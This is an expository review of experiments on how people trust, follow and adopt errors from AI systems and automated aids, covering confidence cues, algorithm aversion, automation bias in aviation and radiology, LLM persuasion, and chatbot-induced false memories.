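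*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared 301 people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' internal confidence. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which users normally don't see. The researchers recorded these probabilities for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old models. They then showed people each model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the questions were chosen to cover the full range of model confidence, from near certainty to near guessing.

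People overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling which answers to doubt. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% of the time for the first two models and 78% for the third. People rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The internal probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

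A second experiment varied the explanations. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and gave long reasons, short reasons or none. People believed the more confident versions more, and they believed long explanations more than short ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could be due to chance.

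Length has a similar effect when people write their own questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Longer answers seemed more "factual and informative", while the density of names and numbers made almost no difference. Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest association with overall ratings. This is partly reasonable, since longer answers often contain more information, but it also gives developers who train models on such ratings a reason to make the models wordy.

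In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Some answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Correctness made the same small difference, with right answers rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and another multiplied a force by a mass instead of dividing.

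People also disagreed about what the label meant. In interviews, some thought 85% confidence meant the answer had an 85% chance of being right, while others thought it meant 85% of the answer was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, leaving the user with nothing to do.

### Does admitting doubt make a model seem less knowledgeable?

Kidd and Birhane worried that chatbots don't signal doubt by hesitating, as people do. If so, adding expressions of doubt should make users believe uncertain answers less, and it usually does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which messages from GPT-4.1 guided people through a puzzle. On average, people rated the correctness of plain messages at 78 out of 100, more detailed ones at 67, and hedged ones at 56. The lower rating for detailed messages is an exception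 to the rule that longer answers seem better, perhaps because detailed instructions are easier to check when the puzzle pieces are in front of you.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that wording had less effect. Their 115 participants read 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot and thought it sounded confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. The study did not vary tone separately from accuracy, so it can't show that tone is irrelevant. But it suggests that readers may overlook mild hedges and still notice a blunt "I am not sure" at the start.

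People can doubt one answer without thinking less of the system that gave it, and there is little evidence on whether hedging lowers their opinion of the system. A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found only three studies that varied how confident an AI system seemed. Hedging appears to do little harm to human experts' reputations. In an experiment described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, students read news articles about cancer research and found the scientist behind it more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientist admitted its limitations. General warnings about AI may do more harm to a system's reputation, since in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) information about the risks made people think language models less competent.

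*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no sign that admitting ignorance gives a system more authority when it does answer, as it would for a careful expert. A system's refusals did not make its other answers seem any more confident. People thought correct answers sounded more confident than invented ones, and invented ones more confident than refusals.

### When a cue deserves to be believed

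A cue such as a confident tone is informative only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it sounds equally sure every time, users can't learn anything from its tone, and each answer has an 80% chance of being right. If it instead hedges on 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 10 of its 80 right ones, 70 of the 75 answers without a hedge are right (93%), compared with 10 of the 25 with one (40%). But if the model spreads the same 25 hedges at random, about 20 will fall on right answers and 5 on wrong ones. Hedged and unhedged answers will then both be right about 80% of the time, and a user who trusts the hedged ones less will doubt right answers for no benefit.

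The puzzle experiment compared the two situations. The researchers placed the hedges in the messages described above using their knowledge of which messages were wrong, and people became better at telling correct messages from incorrect ones. In another group, the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, which was only a weak sign of error. These hedges still lowered perceived correctness, to 62, but people's judgement did not improve similarly.

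People can in principle judge better when to trust a model's answers, as experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show. When the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the confidence implied by the model's internal probabilities, people's beliefs about the model's accuracy came closer to its real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong. Their own final answers did not improve, because most of them didn't know the subject and learning that an answer was doubtful did not give them a better one.

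By default, language models often express doubt poorly. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which models' expressions of doubt did not reliably match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes models from 2023 that reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. AI systems can also remove doubt from a text they pass on. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a cautious text about artificial sweeteners became more assertive as AI systems repeatedly passed it on, and readers found the result more credible than the original.

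A program that writes clear, relevant paragraphs on any subject almost certainly contains more knowledge than ELIZA did, so fluency helps people tell a strong system from a very weak one. But it doesn't help them tell a strong system's right answers from its wrong ones, because both are equally fluent. The machine heuristic doesn't help with this either, since at best it describes what machines are like on average. A human voice or a chat window doesn't even help people tell strong systems from weak ones, because a developer can add either to any system without changing the knowledge it contains.

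Mistakes are the most direct cue for people who can recognise them. On a seven-point scale, participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study trusted advice about two points less when the researchers had classed it as wrong than when they had classed it as right. But participants' ability to recognise mistakes varied with the subject. Only 11% thought the wrong advice about heartburn was accurate, compared with 36% for the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

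## Do people follow machines more than they follow people?

The machine heuristic should make people follow advice more when they think it comes from a machine. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same advice and telling some people that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person. People follow the machine more in some of these experiments and less in others. Much depends on who the human adviser is, whether people have seen the machine make a mistake, and how much they trust their own judgement.

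### The same estimate from an algorithm or from people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight, and let them revise their guess. Some read that the estimate was the average of other participants' guesses, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average. People moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

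The same thing happened when people forecast the chart positions of songs (the figures were 37% and 21%), and even when they guessed how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict this last result, and on average the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 points more weight.

People can follow a machine more than a person without over-trusting it. In another experiment, 671 people estimated a quantity by eye and received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. They moved their estimates 24% of the way towards the person's advice and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. For the best accuracy, they should have moved about 50% towards the person's and nearly 100% towards the algorithm's, so they gave both too little weight, and the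 shortfall was much larger for the algorithm.

The human advisers in most of these experiments were ordinary participants, and it is reasonable to expect an algorithm to beat a stranger's guess. *Putting a human in the loop* describes a stricter test, in which participants knew that the human and algorithmic recommendations were equally accurate. They still delegated the decision to the algorithm in 66% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if only accuracy mattered, and they followed its recommendations more closely. In this test, the "algorithm" label itself does seem to have influenced participants.

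### After a visible mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines how people respond after seeing a machine make mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 people forecast how well real business-school students had done compared with their classmates. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answers, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

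The model was the better choice in every study. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90–97% larger on the task of ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, even those who had seen the model beat the human forecaster were less likely to choose it.

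Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it by about 0.7 standard deviations in the first study and by 0.2 to 0.5 in the other three, based on the test statistics in the paper. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model fell by about 0.5 in the first study, while people who had seen their own errors lost only 0.1 in confidence in themselves. When the human forecaster was someone else, confidence fell by 0.4 for the model and 0.2 for the person. People may therefore be more forgiving of human errors partly because the errors are their own.

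These results are compatible with those of Logg and colleagues, whose participants had seen no mistakes. Participants in the earlier studies either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent before they saw it perform. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with people who had not seen the model perform, and found that 66% chose the model over themselves and 88% chose it over another participant.

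Aversion can also coexist with over-trust. In the largest study, people with no experience of the airline model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually ranked 6 correctly. Those who had seen the model at work expected about 15, still more than twice the true figure, yet seeing it had made them less willing to use it, and they relied on it too little.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

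In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues studied people who had help from a human or an automated aid in a visual detection task. They developed the idea of the perfect automation schema, which might explain why one mistake reduces trust in a machine so much. According to this theory, people know that humans are fallible but expect machines to work perfectly, so they trust a machine more at first. A mistake by the machine then violates a stronger expectation, and trust in it falls below trust in a person who made the same mistake.

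*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* explains that later researchers split the schema into a high expectation of how well automation performs and an all-or-none belief that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two beliefs were only weakly related. Only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after an error, so someone can apparently expect a lot of a machine and still trust it after it makes a mistake.

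Three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, with 823 people in the final samples, tested the schema with a more demanding human comparison, an experienced colleague. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers at an imaginary chemical plant. They had help from an AI, a conventional decision-support program or the colleague, each described as more than 90% reliable. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

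| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical plant | 79 | 67 | 67 |

Half of the participants received one obviously wrong recommendation among the ten. This tended to lower trust, but no more in the machines than in the colleague. Neither of the schema's predictions held. But the researchers had excluded 77 people who copied the wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell over-trust from inattention. The samples may therefore have lacked some of the most trusting participants. Preferences changed when participants imagined applying for a loan themselves. They would rather have had either program than a human assess their application, perhaps because they thought a program would be less biased.

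*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of being human from the effect of being an expert. People did a simulated X-ray task with support from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. People trusted the expert most, the AI second and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors and recovered afterwards, and the study found no difference in how readily people forgave the three. This helps explain the conflict with older studies, in which the human adviser was generally not an expert. People seem to trust a machine more than a stranger or a beginner, but less than a specialist.

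The evidence only partly supports the schema. Participants who expected the airline model to rank 30 states perfectly clearly expected too much of it, but their unrealistic expectations weren't limited to machines. They also expected to rank nearly 17 perfectly themselves, and people actually managed about 2. People penalize a machine's mistakes more than a person's in some settings but not in others. One possible reason is that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw a long run of imperfect forecasts, whereas those in the three online experiments saw a single blunder among good recommendations. Another is that people expect humans to improve. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which gave them some reason to treat a person's past errors as less informative.

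### Is it the label or the argument?

These experiments mostly used bare numbers or brief recommendations, so people had little to judge except the source. A chatbot can also give reasons, and its influence may come from those reasons rather than from people's beliefs about machines.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether people are persuaded more when they think they are talking to an AI or to an "expert". The 955 participants each held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, and each had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. Some were told it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12% and confidence in the other beliefs by about 6%. Neither the label nor a more human tone detectably changed these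 results. The data favoured a statistical model that ignored both label and tone by a factor of about 518,000, but that figure also covers tone and its interactions with the label, so it overstates the evidence about the label alone.

The deception was imperfect. In the "expert" group, 45% wrote comments that clearly treated their partner as human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding the latter did not change the result. A more important limit is that the experiment compared two respectable labels, an AI and an expert, so it can't show that a source with a poor reputation would have persuaded people equally well. Boissin similarly told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that source effects were not a limiting factor in this setting but may matter in others.

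Labels did matter in a similar experiment on a more sensitive subject. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had 554 people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines talk to Claude Sonnet 4. Those in the main groups discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed, and the model had the same instructions whichever label it carried. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 when people thought they were talking to an AI, and by 13 when they thought they were talking to a person with no medical expertise (a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker).

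Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to see a machine as neutral. Participants instead saw the AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. The difference may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have left the human-label group unusually credulous. Still, the machine heuristic seems to have given the AI no advantage here. Suspicion of an AI can also weaken its influence in politics. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people whom the researchers had led most strongly to see a model as biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive.

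The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people without being labelled as AI comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three, the partner argued for a British policy, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and how much further the AI models moved it.

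| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and helped choose the topics. Later, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead over them from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

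The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People could barely detect inaccuracy, since the share of false claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with the feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

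AI was also better than humans at persuading people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

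Some participants probably guessed that such fast replies came from a machine, since the AI seemed more human when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. But the result can be explained without assuming that people believe machines are objective, because human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive.

This does not fully separate the effect of arguments from the effect of apparent expertise. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each extra claim adds a reason, makes people more likely to see an argument they care about, or simply makes the case look strong. If the last explanation is right, a long list of facts works much like an expert's title. Limiting the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. A chatbot can seem knowledgeable because of what it writes, whatever people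 think of machines in general, so advertising may add less once a conversation has started.

### When the machine has the advantage

On average across many experiments, people slightly prefer humans to machines. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion varied with the subject, the wording of the AI label and the way researchers ran the study. People can still strongly prefer machines in particular cases. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

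A second meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies and tries to explain the variation. According to MIT Sloan, it mainly found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for a personal approach, as with sales forecasts. This fits earlier studies, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a program's. In Logg and colleagues' own experiment on romantic attraction, however, people gave an algorithm more weight even though the question was very subjective. But the human advice there came from 48 strangers, who knew the couple no better than the algorithm did. People may prefer advice from friends because friends know them, which many human advisers don't.

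People tend to rely less on an algorithm when they are more confident in their own judgment. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others faced stricter rules. The easier target raised participants' confidence in themselves from 2.7 to 3.2 out of 5, left their confidence in the model about the same, and made them less likely to choose it. Professional experience can have a similar effect. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 national security professionals, who largely ignored advice from any source and, with algorithmic advice, were less accurate than members of the public. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* likewise found that people who were more confident in their ability to match faces gained less from an algorithm's help.

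A machine therefore has the most influence over people who are unsure of themselves, are asking a question that seems to have an objective answer, and have not yet seen the machine fail. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often meets all three conditions. The third can last a long time, because users don't lose trust in a machine over mistakes they can't recognise.

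## How often do people adopt a machine's errors?

How often people adopt a machine's errors varies widely. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues alone, the share who accepted a wrong answer from an AI adviser ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on how sure they had been beforehand, whether the adviser gave reasons, and whether they had learned of its earlier mistakes. Such a rate means little unless we know what the same people would have done without the machine.

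### Obeying a computer that the gauges contradict

In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) compared the errors people made in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they had what they needed to catch its mistakes.

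The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

Later summaries disagree about these error rates, possibly because of a mistake in the NASA report. In that report, Skitka writes that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but the report's own averages imply 59%. The 65% figure matches the share of wrong instructions the students obeyed, which is an error rate. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same three error rates as above.

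According to the published abstract, students without the aid outperformed those with it. They did so on the events where the aid failed, but not on the task as a whole. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 is not in the report but can be calculated from the other numbers by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
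| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid's failures led each student to give about six fewer correct responses, but its correct prompts led to eleven more. Whether that is a net benefit depends on which events matter most. In a real cockpit, wrongly obeying one instruction could do more harm than slightly neglecting eleven gauges.

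On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Yet they sometimes followed it even when the gauges showed that it was wrong. In a follow-up with 144 students, participants obeyed 54% of the wrong instructions, and having a second crew member to help with the monitoring made no detectable difference.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in simulators. Aviation Today reports that nearly all the pilots in one simulation shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough evidence of a fire. In another study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

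### Does expertise protect people?

Experience seems to give radiologists some protection against adopting an AI's errors, but far from enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested category for each that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, they chose correctly only about 20% and 46% of the time.

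These falls compare readers' accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with correct ones, so without an unaided baseline they don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If inexperienced readers would have scored 60% unaided, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing. Sánchez also mentions a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy.

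Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez describes, GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% by itself. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those without it. They evidently missed out on much of the model's potential help.

### When the machine's error is a tempting one

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) includes a comparison with people working unaided, which the mammogram figures lack. Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

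In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 80% of the time.

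Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. However, the 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers without it. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, including those on which people never consulted it. If access made no difference when people didn't use the chatbot, the loss when they did was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. By the same reasoning, right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points when people consulted the chatbot.

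People with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, five percentage points more than people working alone. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65% to 77%.

The results also don't show how carefully people examined the answers. Someone who thinks hard about a misleading explanation and finds it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copies the answer without reading it. People did show some discernment, since they rejected 20% of the wrong answers they received and only 7% of the right ones.

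In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made little difference, as people followed 75% of wrong answers without the limit and 72% with it. In the third, people who were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback followed 58% of wrong answers instead of 80%. They still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

Most experiments don't measure whether people decline to answer when they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The participants faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. They could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so the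 language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a wrong answer.

The table shows the results of one experiment with 843 people. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while others had nothing at stake. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the two reported figures.

| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
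| AI available, nothing at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When people had nothing at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and 17 from questions they would have answered correctly. A measure that counts only people who abandon a correct answer would leave out most of this increase.

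The payments made people more careful, but not enough to protect their earnings. At the rates in the table, the average participant would lose about 36 cents under the payment rule over six questions with the AI, compared with 3 cents without it.

In another experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. With nothing at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

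In the one experiment that measured both confidence and accuracy, average confidence with nothing at stake rose from 30 out of 100 without the AI to 76 with it, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Little of the rise in confidence came from people no longer answering "I don't know" when they had the AI. People without it declined to answer 17% of the questions, and even if they had rated their confidence on all of those as zero, their average on the rest would have been only 36.

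A July 2026 Tom's Guide article, *I put ChatGPT to the test*, is probably about the study by Marcoccia and colleagues. According to the article, AI sharply raised people's confidence while their accuracy "stagnated", but accuracy in the experiments fell by two-thirds, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the groups with nothing at stake. The article credits researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. Marcoccia and colleagues work in Paris, Rome and Milan, but the design described in the article matches theirs.

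In the study, people consulted a model about questions it couldn't answer. But newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, often answered five of the six questions correctly, so accepting their answers could have made people more accurate. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

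People use the same chatbot repeatedly, which should give them a chance to learn how far to rely on it. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then received advice on five of the questions, usually in a short conversation with a language model.

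On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
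|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Only the third experiment's figures measure over-reliance alone, because the adviser's final answer was always wrong. In the others it was wrong about half the time. The third experiment was also the hardest test for the adviser, since the final question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence averaged 95%, compared with 21% and 23% in the first two experiments, which used questions people were unsure about.

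Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. A model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people in the second experiment and 48% in the third. The helpful model persuaded 38% in the third experiment, but the gap between the two models could easily be due to chance.

People learned from feedback, though not always enough. In the first experiment, they followed the model 61% of the time after learning that it had been wrong on all four earlier questions. The researchers estimated that uncertainty alone would have led them to change their minds only about 40% of the time. These participants also rated the model's reliability at just 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed advice they considered unreliable.

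The model's arguments mattered more than simply knowing that an AI had recommended an answer. Across the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people, while one-line hints persuaded only 17%. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants told to argue for a given answer. When the final advice was wrong, the model persuaded 63% of people and the humans 33%. Human experts might have done better, since many of the advisers knew little about the questions.

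People were better at resisting false arguments when they were confident in their own answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for a true answer rather than a false one gave the model an advantage of about 17 points when listeners were 90% confident, but only about one point when they were 50% confident. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others.

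### When the error becomes a memory

In most of these experiments, people knew they were receiving advice. A chatbot can also distort people's memories of something they have already seen or read, as any other source of misleading details can.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some of them then answered questions about it, a few of which contained false details. One group answered in a questionnaire, and another answered to a chatbot based on a language model, which could confirm their wrong answers. The chatbot group formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were not asked these questions, and about 1.7 times as many as the questionnaire group. The chatbot misled people on about 36% of the questions with false details,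 and the number of false memories was about the same a week later.

In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them more.

The chatbots distorted memory more than misleading text alone, whether that text was a questionnaire or a summary. This may be because they discussed and confirmed the false details rather than because they seemed intelligent, but neither experiment separated the two explanations. Errors can also persist without false memories. Vicente and Matute found in 2023 that people kept repeating an AI's mistakes after it had stopped advising them.

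### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Researchers deliberately made most of the systems in these experiments give wrong answers. This lets them compare right and wrong advice on the same question, but the errors may not resemble those of a real product. Jones and colleagues found that language models instructed to defend a false answer abandoned it in 8% of conversations. A model that makes a mistake without such instructions might defend it more consistently, or its mistake might be easier to spot.

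The researchers also decided how often the systems were wrong. The number of errors people adopt depends on two rates:

errors adopted = number of answers × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted

If people accept 80% of wrong answers, they will adopt 40 errors in 100 answers from a system that is wrong half the time, but fewer than two from a system that is wrong 2% of the time. However, the acceptance rate may rise as a system becomes more reliable, because people who rarely encounter errors have less reason to look for them.

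In routine medical work, people can do better with an imperfect machine than without it. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which AI-supported screening detected 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The two methods were equally good at clearing women without cancer.

The choice of questions can raise the rates, because obscure film details and puzzles with tempting wrong answers are harder to check from memory than most everyday facts. But experiments that used only easy questions would probably underestimate the problem, since chatbot users often don't know the answer.

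Participants also had little to lose. Many were students taking part for course credit, and Jones and colleagues did not pay for accuracy. Larger stakes might make people more careful, although the lawyers who submitted invented cases in 2023 had a lot to lose and didn't check them. Participants often couldn't look up the answer elsewhere, as a person using a chatbot at home can. Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who reported using outside sources.

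## Does saying you trust automation predict adopting its errors?

People who report more trust in an automated system tend to accept more of its output, including its errors, but the relationship is inconsistent and can be weak. In some experiments, people's ratings of a system account for about a third of the variation in how many of its errors they adopt, and in others they account for almost none. This matters for the audits that Kidd and Birhane proposed, which would depend on such ratings.

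### What a trust rating measures

The best-known questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, such as that the system is dependable, and five express distrust, such as that it is deceptive. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. Reversing them keeps a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for strong trust. Someone who gives every statement a 6 scores only 4.3, whereas someone who gives 6 to the trust statements and 2 to the distrust statements scores 6.

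McGrath and colleagues tested the scale on AI systems in 2025 and found that it measured trust in them well. They also produced a three-statement version for experiments that need frequent ratings. Scores on both versions predicted how far people intended to rely on an AI's recommendations, which may differ from how far they actually do.

Other researchers ask for a single trust rating, which takes a few seconds and can be repeated after every decision. Still others don't ask about trust and treat reliance as a measure of it. That links trust and reliance by definition, so their results can't test whether one predicts the other.

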